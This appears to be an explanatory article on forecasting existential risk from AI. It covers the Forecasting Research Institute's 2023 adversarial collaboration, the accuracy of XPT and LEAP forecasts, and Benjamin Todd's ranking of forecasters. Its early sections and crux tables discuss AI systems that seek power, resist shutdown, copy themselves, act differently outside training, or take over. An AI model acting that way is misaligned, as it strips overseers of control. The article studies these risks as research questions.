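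Even if trends are steep, people could still disagree about the risk. Of the 22 participants in the 2023 study, ten thought explosive economic growth from AI would make catastrophe more likely, eight thought it would make catastrophe less likely, and four expected no net effect. Those expecting less risk argued that if AI makes everyone rich, people must have learned to control it.

So a high estimate also needs the premise that control will fail. Stella, a concerned participant, put one version this way: "Eventually, someone will make a highly intelligent system tasked with pursuing an unbounded goal." An unbounded goal is one that an AI can always pursue further, such as making as much money as possible. Whatever its goal, an AI will achieve more of it if it has more resources and nobody switches it off, so AI systems with very different aims may all come to seek power and resist shutdown,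 which researchers call instrumental convergence. Careful developers could build AI with more modest goals, but Stella doubted that a system limited enough to be safe could stop one without limits.

In another version of the argument, even a careful developer may train an AI that behaves well throughout training only because it has learned something that happens to coincide with what its makers wanted. It may then act differently in circumstances the training did not cover. Riley thought that only a very narrow set of goals would lead a powerful AI to preserve human civilization and its autonomy. Stella pointed out that many competent people had worked on the problem for years and made very little progress.

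The sceptics accepted that an AI could have dangerous goals, but saw no good reason to think it likely. Gus suggested that an AI might be just as happy doing pure mathematics as "deciding these carbon things need squashing". Ash and Dean noted that violence and deception use up resources, so an AI could often get what it wanted more easily without them. Another sceptic expected AI systems to absorb human values because they learn from human writing. The concerned group replied that an AI can imitate people without sharing their motives, much as a person can learn to predict an animal's behaviour without thinking like the animal.

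Blake's objection is harder to answer. Blake thought that the theory of AI risk could not be checked by experiment or with mathematics that captures the problem, as theories in most fields can. Demonstrations of the risk would make this objection much weaker than it was in 2023, and many sceptics said that such demonstrations would shift their views. But the sceptics thought a demonstration unlikely. Their median estimate was a 1% chance that evaluators would find by 2030 that AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down, while the concerned group's median was 25%.

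The groups' forecasts for different routes to extinction show how much their disagreement depends on the AI's own goals. The concerned group gave a 12% chance that an AI would cause extinction intentionally by 2100, 3% that one would do so unintentionally, and 0.5% that people would do it by misusing AI. The sceptics' medians were 0.02%, 0.01% and 0.03%, respectively. The groups' estimates differed by a factor of 600 for intentional extinction by an AI, but only about 17 for misuse. If the sceptics were relying mainly on remote villages surviving, the gap should be about as wide for misuse, because the villages would be just as remote if a person were directing the AI.

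### Losing control without dying out

All of these forecasts concern death or collapse. Many people who worry about AI are more afraid that humans will permanently lose control of their future, which could happen with most people still alive.

In a comment on the Forecasting Research Institute's online summary of the 2023 study, a reader called Ryan estimated that FRI's definition of existential catastrophe covered only about a quarter of the AI takeovers he expected. In one of several examples he gave of takeovers it would miss, AI systems seize power violently and kill hundreds of millions of people, then leave the survivors a billionth of all resources, which is enough for them to live well. In another, AI systems gain legal rights, respect property and outcompete people until they own nearly everything. Neither would count as an existential catastrophe under FRI's definition, because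 the economy grows and the population stays far above a million.

FRI replied that it had wanted a broader definition, close to Ord's, which covers any destruction of humanity's long-term potential, but could not find a satisfactory test for when that had happened. Advisers from the concerned side thought extinction and collapse would capture enough of the risk, and the group's 20% estimate suggests that they captured a lot of it. FRI tried to cover the rest with a question about AI displacing humans, but concedes that a "yes" could include cases where people happily leave decisions to trustworthy AI advisers. Some participants did not see displacement as bad.

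The sceptics' best reason for doubting extinction is the difficulty of killing everyone. That reason does not apply to loss of control, because an AI could run the world without searching jungle villages for survivors. Their other reasons, that AI will be slow to gain power and that people will respond to warnings, still apply. The XPT superforecasters' median of 0.38% for extinction is therefore not an estimate of the risk of loss of control.

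The groups were also much closer on harms short of extinction. For example, the sceptics put the chance that misuse of AI would cause a large fall in human well-being by 2100 at 4%, and the concerned group put it at 2%.

### How modest differences multiply

Alexander splits extinction from AI into a series of steps, which helps show how reasonable people can reach very different estimates. The table uses a similar chain, in which each step assumes that the one before it has happened. **Its numbers are illustrative, and no XPT forecaster gave them.**

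| Step | Sceptical forecaster | Worried forecaster |
|---|---|---|
| AI far more capable than people exists by 2100 | 40% | 80% |
| If so, people permanently lose control of it by 2100 | 7.5% | 15% |
| If so, humanity goes extinct by 2100 | 12.5% | 25% |
| All three | 0.375% | 3% |

The sceptic's estimate is half the other's at each of the three steps, so the final estimate is an eighth as high. That is almost exactly the ratio between the XPT superforecasters' 0.38% and the AI specialists' 3%. The 40% in the first row is plausible. In Astral Codex Ten, Alexander guessed that XPT forecasters would give about an 80% chance of human-level AI by 2100 and a 50% chance that something far beyond human ability would follow, which multiply to 40%.

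Suppose the worried forecaster persuades the sceptic to raise the estimate for the first step from 40% to 80%. The sceptic's total rises from 0.375% to 0.75%, still only a quarter of the worried forecaster's 3%. To reach 3%, the sceptic has to accept the other's estimates for all three steps. This is one reason a good argument about a single point may barely change someone's final number.

The first two steps of the chain give the chance of losing control, which is 3% for the sceptic and 12% for the worried forecaster. The worried forecaster's estimate is then four times the sceptic's, down from eight times for the full chain, but the difference grows from less than three percentage points to nine.

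The steps need not contribute equally. XPT specialists' median estimate was six times the superforecasters' even when both assumed human-level AI by 2070, so most of the real gap probably comes from the later steps. Modest differences also cannot explain the gap in the 2023 study, where the concerned group's estimate of 20% was about 167 times the sceptics' 0.12%. The two groups gave nearly the same probability of powerful AI, so they would have to differ by a factor of about 13 on both loss of control and extinction if those two steps contributed equally.

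A chain like this also tends to produce low estimates, because each extra step can only reduce the total. Yael, a concerned participant, summed up the sceptics' case as "Extinction looks conjunctive", meaning that many things must all go wrong, and the concerned group's case as "Non-extinction looks conjunctive", meaning that many things must all go right. Both can sound right, but they can give very different estimates. If extinction requires five things to go wrong and each has a 30% chance, the risk is 0.24%, whereas if survival requires five things to go right and each has a 95% chance, the risk is about 23%.

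One XPT participant suspected that people drift towards 50% on any step they cannot picture clearly. Someone who gave 50% for every step would get about 3% from a chain of five steps and 0.4% from a chain of eight. Two forecasters who knew equally little could then give estimates that differ by a factor of eight only because one of them divided the scenario into more steps.

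## The 2023 follow-up study and the explanations for the disagreement

Participants in the XPT may have disagreed about AI because they had never heard each other out. They had argued about it in writing, alongside dozens of other questions, and often with teammates who had stopped replying. In April and May 2023, FRI tested this explanation with its adversarial collaboration, in which 22 people spent eight weeks on the question of whether AI will cause an existential catastrophe by 2100.

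### Who took part and how far they moved

FRI drew the 11 sceptics, nine superforecasters and two domain experts, from the XPT. All had put the chance of extinction from AI below 1%, and all had impressed FRI or other participants with their reasoning. The 11 concerned participants were AI safety researchers and generalist researchers who knew the subject, and several had strong public records as short-run forecasters. To find them, FRI started with names suggested by staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the study, and looked for people it expected to put the chance above 10%.

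FRI paid participants by the hour, for up to ten hours a week. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31. The sceptics had more to do, because FRI asked them to read *Most Important Century*, a series of essays by Holden Karnofsky, along with other material on AI risk. Most of them also attended three question sessions with experts from DeepMind, Open Philanthropy and ARIA, a British government research agency. Every two weeks, each participant had a video call with someone from the other group, and each had to summarise the other's view. Rosenberg and colleagues report these forecasts of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100:

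| Group | Median at start | Median at end | Mean at start | Mean at end | Range at end |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sceptics | 0.10% | 0.12% | 0.54% | 0.46% | 0.0001% to 2% |
| Concerned | 25% | 20% | 28.4% | 23.8% | 2.4% to 55% |

The gap between the medians shrank from about 25 percentage points to about 20, almost entirely because concerned participants became less worried. Six of them lowered their forecasts and none raised one. Of the six, three credited the political response to GPT-4 rather than the sceptics' arguments, one had learned more about how often species died out after humans arrived, one now thought a non-catastrophic AI takeover was more likely, and one gave no reason.

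Five sceptics raised their forecasts, four lowered them, and another raised a forecast only to correct a typing error. The sceptics' median rose slightly while their mean fell, so the group did not clearly move in either direction.

The median of 11 forecasts is one person's forecast, so a single change of mind can shift it. FRI also chose the participants because they disagreed, so the study can't be used to infer how far apart experts and superforecasters are in general. By the end, the highest forecast among the sceptics was 2% and the lowest among the concerned participants was 2.4%, so the two groups' forecasts still did not overlap.

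### How FRI measured a crux

FRI looked for cruxes, which are short-run questions, usually due to be answered by 2030, whose answers would most change people's beliefs about the long-run risk from AI. It weighted the size of each possible change by its likelihood. The answer to a crux need not bring two people's views closer together, and some answers would push them further apart. The team and the participants came up with about 250 ideas. FRI turned 33 of them into questions that took participants about ten minutes each, and asked them to spend about an hour on each of four more detailed questions.

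For each question, participants gave the chance that the event would happen and the chance of an AI catastrophe if it did. FRI then worked out the chance of catastrophe if the event did not happen. Writing U for the catastrophe and C for the event, the formula is:

P(U if not C) = [P(U) − P(C) × P(U if C)] / [1 − P(C)]

FRI defines the value of information for one person as how much that person should expect to learn about U from finding out about C. This is the expected fall in their uncertainty about U, where the uncertainty of a forecast p is −p log p − (1 − p) log(1 − p). Uncertainty is largest at 50% and zero at 0% and 100%. FRI expresses the result as a share of what the person would expect to learn from finding out the answer to U itself, which is the maximum possible.

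Suppose a concerned participant puts the probability of the catastrophe at 25% and considers an event with a 20% chance of happening. If it happens, her forecast drops to 6.2%, and if it doesn't, her forecast rises to 29.7%. Learning whether the event happens would remove only about 5% of her uncertainty on average. The best question for the median concerned participant would remove about the same share, and the best one for the median sceptic would remove nearly 10%.

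For two people, FRI uses the value of discrimination, which measures how much less, or more, they should expect to disagree once they know the answer. The question that did best concerned METR, an organisation that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities and was then called ARC Evals. It asked whether METR or a similar group would conclude by the end of 2030 that leading AI models could copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid shutdown outside the laboratory. FRI illustrates the measure with Blake, a sceptic, and Yael, a concerned participant:

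| | Blake | Yael | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of catastrophe now | 0.20% | 22.9% | 22.7 |
| Chance that testers find these abilities | 15% | 31.5% | |
| Chance of catastrophe if they do | 0.22% | 30.5% | 30.3 |
| Chance of catastrophe if they don't | 0.196% | 19.4% | 19.2 |

To average the last two gaps, FRI needs a single probability that the testers will find the abilities, so it takes the geometric mean of Blake's and Yael's odds. Blake's 15% is odds of 0.176 and Yael's 31.5% is odds of 0.460, so the combined odds are √(0.176 × 0.460) = 0.285, or a probability of about 22%. The expected gap is then 0.22 × 30.3 + 0.78 × 19.2, or about 21.7 points.

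That is one point less than the current gap. FRI reports a gap of 21.48 points, a reduction of 5.35%, apparently because it measures disagreement on a logarithmic scale and then applies the percentage to the gap in points. By either method, the best question in the study would reduce the gap between these two people by about a twentieth.

If testers found the abilities, Blake and Yael would disagree more than they do now, because Yael would become much more worried and Blake hardly at all. The expected narrowing comes from the case where testers find nothing and Yael becomes less worried. It also depends on using Blake's 15% probability that testers will find the abilities, which lowers the expected gap from 22.7 points to about 20.9. With Yael's 31.5%, the expected gap stays at 22.7 points, because the possible rise and fall in her forecast cancel out, as they must for anyone whose forecasts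 are consistent.

Even so, this question would reduce disagreement more than any other for 49 of the 121 possible pairs of a sceptic and a concerned participant, counting both its quick and detailed versions. The next best question ranked first for seven pairs. FRI warns that with so few participants, much of the ranking of the cruxes could be due to chance, although this question stayed near the top for the concerned group after an analysis of the uncertainty.

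### Different expectations for the next decade

Perhaps the groups disagree about 2100 because they expect different things to happen by 2030. They did disagree about many near-term events. The table gives medians, each calculated separately, so the figures in a row may not be exactly consistent with each other.

| Event by 2030 | Chance: concerned | Chance: sceptics | Concerned group's risk if yes / if no | Sceptics' risk if yes / if no |
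|---|---|---|---|---|
| US government requires testing before AI systems are released | 80% | 10% | 21% / 21% | 0.10% / 0.10% |
| Testers find that AI can copy itself, acquire resources and avoid shutdown | 25% | 1% | 25% / 22.8% | 1% / 0.10% |
| Developers try to disable an AI system costing $10 million or more after it seeks power | 30% | 5% | 30% / 17.8% | 0.20% / 0.12% |
| Median XPT superforecaster puts AI extinction at 5% or more | 30% | 5% | 28% / 16.7% | 1% / 0.02% |
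| Three of five named AI alignment researchers halve their estimate of the risk | 20% | 3% | 6% / 32.4% | 0.10% / 0.10% |
| Experts chosen by the concerned group accept a theoretical solution to alignment | 5% | 5% | 2% / 23.8% | 0.10% / 0.10% |
| Two major powers are formally at war for at least a year | 11.5% | 2% | 40% / 18.9% | 0.20% / 0.12% |

The widest gap between the two groups, 70 points, was over compulsory testing, but the median member of each group would not change their forecast of catastrophe whatever happened on that question. The same was true of five other questions, including whether American economic growth would average 4% a year and whether AI would become a partisan issue. More than half of each group saw no connection between growth of that size and AI risk, and several members pointed out that America had grown at 4% before without AI.

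On some technical questions, the sceptics' forecasts were similar to or higher than the concerned group's. On AI's ability to write code, the concerned group gave 65% and the sceptics 70%. On its ability to solve new mathematical problems, the concerned group gave 10% and the sceptics 20%.

FRI uses a hypothetical example to show what the data would look like if different near-term expectations fully explained the disagreement. Alice puts the chance of extinction from AI at 1% and Bob puts it at 40%, but both would say 90% if AI caused explosive economic growth by 2030 and less than 1% if it did not. They disagree only about how likely that growth is, so by 2030 they would nearly agree about the risk. The study found no question that would resolve the disagreement this way. Even if testers found that AI could copy itself and avoid shutdown, the median sceptic would put the risk at 1% and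 the median concerned participant would put it at 25%.

The study could have missed some of the effect. Rosenberg and colleagues asked about one event at a time, so they do not know how much a sceptic's forecast would change if several alarming things happened together. Sceptics and concerned participants may also have pictured different events when they read the same question. For example, someone who thinks AI is harmless might assume that a "yes" to the question about AI resisting shutdown would rest on a technicality.

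A low forecast also limits how much a person can expect to change it. Someone who gives 0.1% cannot consistently see more than a 10% chance of raising that to 1%, because the average of her possible future forecasts would then exceed 0.1%. For the questions FRI tested, different expectations about 2030 explain little of the gap, and how much they would explain in combination is unknown.

The groups' forecasts for the next thousand years were much closer. The median concerned participant put the chance of a very bad outcome from AI, including mass death or misery short of extinction, at 40%, and the median sceptic put it at 30%. The concerned group put the risk at 35% before 2100, 3% in the following century and 1% in the eight centuries after that, whereas the sceptics put most of the risk after 2100.

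Some of this agreement comes from the wider definition. For the period before 2100, the concerned group's estimate for the wider set of outcomes was less than five times the sceptics' 7.6%, while its estimate for existential catastrophe was 167 times the sceptics'. At least three-quarters of the concerned group still gave a higher chance of at least one of the bad outcomes than the median sceptic did.

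In Astral Codex Ten, one of the 11 sceptics objected to readings of the study that made the group sound relaxed. According to this sceptic, the group broadly agreed that even a risk of 0.1% to 1% is frighteningly high and that too few people are working on it. Another sceptic told FRI that a 1% chance of AI killing 60% of humanity should get the same policy response as a 25% chance.

### Shallow engagement with the arguments

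Several readers of the XPT results suspected that the superforecasters had not properly understood the case for worrying about AI. Others thought the experts spent too much time with people who already agreed with them. If either explanation were right, eight weeks of moderated argument should have brought the groups' views closer together.

At the end, FRI asked everyone for the three best arguments on each side. The concerned participants' summaries of the sceptical case largely matched what the sceptics wrote, and the sceptics summarised the concerned case about as well. That is good evidence that the two groups understood each other, though FRI did the judging. A stricter test would have had outsiders guess which side had written each list. Seven of the 11 sceptics said they were satisfied with the concerned group, and six of the 11 concerned participants said the same about the sceptics.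 Three concerned participants were dissatisfied, and some people on both sides still felt misunderstood.

The study is a better test of whether sceptics can be persuaded than of whether concerned participants can. The sceptics spent 80 hours on it, with assigned reading and expert seminars, and the case for concern did not persuade them. The concerned participants spent less than half as long, and FRI gave them no comparable instruction in the sceptics' arguments.

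Small changes of mind are also common in adversarial collaborations. In *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, about 34% of scholars who had taken part in one reported that beliefs had shifted, 24% reported no shift, and 41% said it was complicated. Some of those scholars could discuss new experiments they had run, whereas the participants in FRI's study had no way to observe 2100. More effort might still help, and FRI wonders whether a smaller group meeting in person would make more progress, but shallow engagement seems a poor explanation for a gap this size.

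### Lack of technical knowledge

The superforecasters knew less about AI than the people they were arguing with, and some admitted it. Blake and Eve said they were out of their depth when forecasting the price of computing power. If ignorance had made the sceptics complacent, they would have expected less from AI than the concerned group did. They expected less on some questions, such as sudden gains in efficiency (2% against 15%) and robotics (5% against 20%), but not on coding, mathematics or whether AI would outperform people at nearly all cognitive work by 2100.

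"Technical knowledge" could also mean either knowing how machine learning works or knowing the arguments for why it might be dangerous. The 2025 survey in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* measured these separately. In it, 111 AI experts reported how well they knew four ideas from machine learning, such as logistic regression, and four from AI safety, such as instrumental convergence, and how far they agreed with nine statements about AI risk.

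Almost all respondents knew the basic machine-learning ideas, but 63% had never heard of instrumental convergence or knew only the name. The survey's summary lists the share who had heard of it as 21%, which is inconsistent with that figure. The least concerned experts were the least familiar with the safety ideas, while the most concerned were slightly less familiar with machine learning than the others.

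So a better grasp of machine learning would probably not have made the superforecasters more worried, since many people who have it are unworried. Unfamiliarity with the safety arguments is a more promising explanation and fits the survey, but FRI's sceptics did learn those arguments. By the end of the study, some of them listed instrumental convergence among the concerned group's best arguments, yet the sceptics' median forecast was 0.12%.

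The survey provides limited evidence. Its author emailed 1,090 people and about 10% replied, and experts with strong feelings about AI risk may have been more likely to answer. About 9% of respondents, roughly ten people, were safety researchers, and most of them came from the same Cambridge fellowship as the author. Agreement ratings on a five-point scale also can't be read as probabilities of extinction. In the survey, 77% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks and 43% thought people generally overstated those risks, so at least a fifth must have agreed with both.

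### Self-selection into AI safety work

People who think AI may kill everyone are more likely than others to take a job trying to prevent it, so safety researchers' high estimates might mostly reflect who joined the field rather than what they learned there. The survey results fit this explanation. On a scale where 5 means strong agreement, safety researchers averaged 1.57 on the statement that catastrophic risks from AI are overstated, compared with 3.27 for academics and 3.57 for people in industry.

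The same pattern would appear if people became worried by studying the problem. Telling these explanations apart would require a record of what people believed before they entered the field and some years later, which neither the survey nor FRI's study has. Even if selection explains the pattern, the worried people could be right, just as doctors who specialise in a disease because they already thought it serious could be right about it.

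FRI's study cannot settle this, because FRI selected the participants. It picked the concerned group for being worried about AI, with help from a funder that shares that worry, so the group's 20% estimate does not represent AI researchers in general. The sceptics do not represent superforecasters in general either, since some superforecasters are alarmed. According to a remark in Astral Codex Ten's discussion of the study, at least ten other superforecasters are very concerned about AI risk.

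The study shows how much each side relies on its own circle. For the sceptics, the most informative question resolving by 2030 was whether superforecasters would raise their estimates. For the concerned group, it was whether five leading alignment researchers would lower theirs. Seven of the nine sceptics who answered the question about the researchers would not change their forecast at all. Gus, one of the sceptics, explained that if the researchers' reasoning did not convince him now, he saw no reason to follow them when they changed their minds.

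The concerned group was more willing to learn from the other side. Its median forecast would fall from 25% to about 17% if the superforecasters stayed unworried. FRI thinks people took a change of mind among those they trust as a sign of new evidence, which would be reasonable, but it could not rule out that they were simply deferring. Either way, people who join one of these communities will probably end up trusting different people from those who join the other.

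### How much evidence an unprecedented claim needs

The remaining explanation is that the groups started from different assumptions about how the world works. The sceptics assumed that the world usually changes slowly, and they distrusted arguments that relied on many theoretical steps. The concerned participants gave such arguments more weight and expected the arrival of something smarter than humans to go badly for humans.

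The cruxes fit this account. A theoretical solution to alignment would cut the median concerned participant's estimate from 25% to 2% but leave the median sceptic's unchanged. The sceptics would respond to demonstrations. Their median would rise from 0.1% to 1.3% if AI caused two disasters, the second deadlier than the first, and to 1% if testers found that AI could copy itself and avoid shutdown.

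A tenfold update is large, but it leaves the sceptics far below the concerned group. Under Bayes' rule, a person should multiply their odds on a claim by how many times likelier the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false. Evidence ten times likelier under the worried view would raise a sceptic from 0.1% to about 1%, but reaching 20% would take evidence about 250 times likelier. A sceptic could therefore respond correctly to a frightening demonstration and still seem complacent to someone who started at 25%. The dispute is then mostly about starting probabilities, which one more piece of evidence will not settle.

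This explanation is also uncertain. FRI inferred these outlooks from the comments and forecasts of 22 participants and had no separate measure of them. Someone who already thinks extinction very unlikely will tend to find any theoretical argument for it weak, so the low estimate may cause the distrust of theory rather than result from it.

The 2025 survey offers some independent support, because its experts' beliefs fell into clusters. Those who saw future AI as a tool without goals of its own also tended to think that people could always switch it off and that others exaggerated the dangers. A second cluster centred on AI as an agent that would develop a drive for self-preservation. But these correlations could be fairly weak, as the threshold for including them was only 0.25.

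Personality differences might also explain the disagreement. The sceptics met more deadlines, answered more emails and spent longer on each question, and some early reviewers guessed that the concerned group would score higher on openness to experience. FRI did not test participants' personalities.

In its online summary, the Forecasting Research Institute says it wants to learn whether the same split over theoretical arguments appears in debates unrelated to AI, and whether people who trust such arguments forecast better or worse. Most of the study's questions resolve by 2030, and it will then be possible to see which group's expectations were right. The institute leaves open how much to trust that group's forecasts for 2100.

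## Which group has been more accurate so far

By mid-2025, 38 of the shorter-run questions in the XPT had known outcomes. In September 2025, FRI's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* compared those outcomes with participants' 2022 forecasts and reported that superforecasters and domain experts were about equally accurate overall. The experts were more accurate on AI, although both groups greatly underestimated progress.

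### The 38 resolved questions

The XPT had 172 questions, apparently counting each deadline of a question separately. The resolved ones cover AI, renewable energy, carbon capture, nuclear weapons and bioweapons. According to *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?*, participants last changed their forecasts on 31 October 2022, a month before ChatGPT came out.

Some answers are in dollars per kilogram and others are probabilities, so nobody can simply add up the errors. The Forecasting Research Institute reports accuracy in standard deviations, which measure how far a score is from the average relative to the typical spread of scores. If the scores follow a bell curve, a forecaster one standard deviation above the average is more accurate than about 84% of the others.

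The most accurate group of XPT participants beat the least accurate by only 0.18 standard deviations, which would put a typical member of the better group at about the 57th percentile of the other. Superforecasters scored almost the same as experts who were forecasting within their own subject. None of these differences was statistically significant, so luck alone could easily have produced them. The groups may still differ in skill, because 38 questions, several of them about the same technologies, are probably too few to detect a small difference.

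Both groups did far better than the educated members of the public whom FRI surveyed. The public scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median XPT participant, equivalent to the gap between the 50th and 3rd percentiles.

Individual participants' forecasts were no more accurate than forecasts that assumed no change or extended the current trend. These simple forecasts did well partly because many questions concerned rare events that did not happen or quantities that move slowly. The median of the participants' forecasts was more accurate than a single participant's by about one standard deviation. Weak evidence suggests that the median beat the no-change forecast, but it was only about as accurate as extending the trend, which an official could have done in 2022 without convening a tournament.

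### How far both groups underestimated AI

Three of the AI questions concerned standard tests of language models: MATH (competition mathematics problems), MMLU (multiple-choice questions on dozens of subjects) and QuALITY (questions about long passages of text). Another concerned the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students, where AI systems reached gold-medal level in July 2025. The table gives the probability each group assigned to the actual outcome, according to the Forecasting Research Institute. The last two columns apply the Brier formula to those probabilities. For example, the superforecasters' score for the Olympiad is (1 − 0.023)² = 0.955.

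| Result | Experts' probability | Superforecasters' probability | Experts' Brier score | Superforecasters' Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 21.4% | 9.3% | 0.618 | 0.823 |
| MMLU | 25% | 7.2% | 0.563 | 0.861 |
| QuALITY | 43.5% | 20.1% | 0.319 | 0.638 |
| Olympiad gold | 8.6% | 2.3% | 0.835 | 0.955 |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% | 0.584 | 0.819 |

The usual baseline of 0.25 is too strict here. The probability for a test score is presumably the chance that a group gave to a result at least that high. Outcomes would fall throughout a well-calibrated forecaster's predicted range, so over many questions her probabilities would average 50% and her Brier scores would average a third. Both groups scored much worse than that.

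This way of scoring also favours forecasters who expect a lot of progress. A forecaster who was certain that AI would get full marks on everything would score zero, the best possible score. The Brier scores in the table therefore measure how much the results surprised each group, and FRI's overall scores are a fairer comparison.

The results surprised the superforecasters more, which is evidence that the experts understood AI progress better. The ratio of the two groups' probabilities for each result is a rough measure of how strong that evidence is. The experts gave the MATH result 2.3 times the probability that the superforecasters did, and the ratios for the other three results were 3.5, 2.2 and 3.7. The results were not independent, since better language models probably account for all of them. Counted as one surprise, they favour the experts by somewhere between two and four to one,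 which is far from decisive. If they had been independent, the four ratios together would have multiplied the odds on the experts by about 65.

Both AI experts and superforecasters had underestimated progress on tests such as MATH in an earlier experiment, which the computer scientist Jacob Steinhardt ran from 2021 to 2023. According to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of the field, the real scores fell at the far upper end of the ranges both groups had predicted.

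### Climate technology, where the experts did worse

Superforecasters and experts both expected too much progress on climate technology, and the experts expected more. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the median forecasts were $4.50 from superforecasters and $3.50 from experts. Machines that capture carbon dioxide directly from the air removed 0.01 million tonnes that year, while the median forecasts were 0.32 million from superforecasters and 0.60 million from experts.

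The experts generally expected more change than superforecasters did, which may explain both their errors on climate and their better results on AI. Expecting more change helped them on software, which a company can improve and release to millions of people within months, but hurt them when progress required someone to finance and build industrial plants. It could also explain why the two groups were similarly accurate overall, though with so few questions this is only a guess.

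### LEAP forecasts that events have overtaken

LEAP, FRI's survey panel, began in 2025, so its members knew about ChatGPT and later developments. They still underestimated AI's performance on several tests. The table draws on FRI's posts about the panel and an article by panel member Benjamin Todd, *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026).

| Test | Date of forecast | Forecast | Latest result |
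|---|---|---|---|
| LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard), difficult programming problems | 20 November to 20 December 2025 | Median expert: 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030 | 33% shortly after the survey closed, according to FRI; 53% by the end of 2025, according to Todd |
| METR's 80% time horizon, the length of task that AI completes four times out of five | Apparently 20 April to 11 May 2026 | Most panelists: 3 hours by the end of 2026 | 3 hours in April 2026 |
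| FrontierMath (Tiers 1–3), very hard mathematics problems | August 2025 or soon after | Todd: 32% by the end of 2026 and 97% in 2030; most panelists gave less | 40% at the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026 |

The programming forecast proved wrong soonest. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* notes that soon after the survey ended, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33% on LiveCodeBench Pro, a score the median expert had expected in 2030. The benchmark's problems change over time, so later scores could be lower, but the institute says the forecast will resolve at 33% or more regardless.

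A reader commenting under FRI's post argued that AI as a whole had improved less than the leading model's score suggested. The set has only 15 problems, so each one is worth almost seven percentage points. When FRI asked the question, the four best models had each solved one problem, and together they had solved three different ones. GPT-5.2 solved five, two of which none of those four had solved. The objection is fair, but it does not make the forecast more accurate, because FRI asked about the best score of any single model. Todd's higher figure of 53% would mean eight problems out of 15, and he may be counting a different model.

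The panel's error on METR's time horizon may be due more to some panelists not having heard the latest results than to poor foresight. The Forecasting Research Institute asked the panel about METR's measure in the spring of 2026. If that is the question Todd is scoring, AI reached the panel's December figure before the survey closed, or even before it opened. Todd forecast six hours by the end of the year, with a range of about five to nine, and thinks he is on track.

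Any list of forecasts that events have already overtaken will contain only forecasts that were too low. A new record shows at once that a forecast for December was too low, whereas nobody can call a forecast too high until December has passed. Comparing forecasts with results at their deadlines avoids this bias. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* does so for a separate survey, and the results are much kinder to forecasters:

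| Test | Score when people forecast | Median forecast for 2025 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench, open-ended machine-learning problems | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-Bench Verified, software repairs | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench, professional cybersecurity tasks | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld, simple computer use | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |

The median forecast was almost exactly right on two tests, too low on two and too high on one. Around the time of the survey, OpenAI announced a much stronger model, o3, which raised the best FrontierMath score from 2% to 24%. This probably helped some of those who answered. Even so, the survey's FrontierMath forecast of 40% for the end of 2025 was higher than the 32% that Todd, one of LEAP's more optimistic members, later gave for the end of 2026. People can forecast AI test scores well a year ahead, and LEAP's panelists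 could have been much closer.

Both groups on the panel have raised their estimates of AI's importance. In the summer of 2025 and again in the spring of 2026, FRI asked how important a technology AI would be by 2040, on a scale where 10 means as important as the rise of humans. Among people who answered both times, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. The superforecasters' average rose about twice as much, closing roughly half of the gap between the groups.

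### Todd's ranking of the forecasters

In his article, Todd goes beyond LEAP and ranks several groups by how well they anticipated the 18 months to October 2026. He thinks superforecasters and the general public underestimated progress the most. AI researchers and other experts also underestimated it, but by less. Leaders of AI companies were, in his view, mostly slightly too optimistic. His rule of thumb is that what they predicted for six months ahead took between six and 18 months.

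Todd compares individual forecasts with outcomes and judges whether each was too slow, about right or too fast. Some of his evidence is about revenue and work, which addresses the objection that AI only does well on tests. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined annualised revenue of $90 billion by the end of 2026, and the companies had reached $100 billion by July. Most forecasters expected AI to assist with 4% of work tasks by the end of 2025, and the figure was 5.7%. Even *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI takes off unusually fast, projected that the largest AI company would be earning $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic was earning about $65 billion. Overall, however, events have moved at 70% to 90% of the speed in that scenario.

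AI researchers' worst miss was in mathematics. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 researchers, the median respondent did not expect AI to solve a famous open problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem, until about 2054. OpenAI announced a solution to one in September 2026. Mathematicians have not formally validated it, and Todd says that could take several years. In late November, Zvi Mowshowitz reported in *AI #196*, an issue of his weekly newsletter, that Claude and Levent Alpoge had proved the Riemann Hypothesis, another Millennium Prize problem. Their proof is in Lean, a language that lets a computer check each step. Todd had given AI a 7% chance of solving such a problem by the end of 2027. If either result holds up, his Brier score on that question will be (1 − 0.07)² = 0.865, worse than the XPT experts' score on the Olympiad.

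His explanation for his own errors probably applies to other people's too. AI progress sped up in 2024, and in early 2025 nobody could tell whether the faster pace would last, so he often forecast halfway between the fast and slow trends. He also did not appreciate that on a steady exponential path, a rise from 2% to 4% is as big a step as a rise from 10% to 20%. Someone who reads the early rise as two percentage points will expect 6% next, when another doubling would bring it to 8%.

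There is reason to be careful with Todd's ranking because he has a stake in it. In March 2025 he published an article arguing that there was a significant chance of AGI by 2030, and many readers accused him of believing company hype. A finding that almost everyone was too cautious makes that article look better. He is also a LEAP panelist, so he is scoring his own forecasts along with everyone else's. However, he reports his own bad misses and says his forecast of $225 billion in revenue for the leading AI companies by the end of 2026 may prove too high. He also agrees that forecasters who expected little effect on economic growth and employment by now were right.

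His timing also favours the optimists. He wrote in October 2026, when forecasts for December could already have proved too low but not yet too high.

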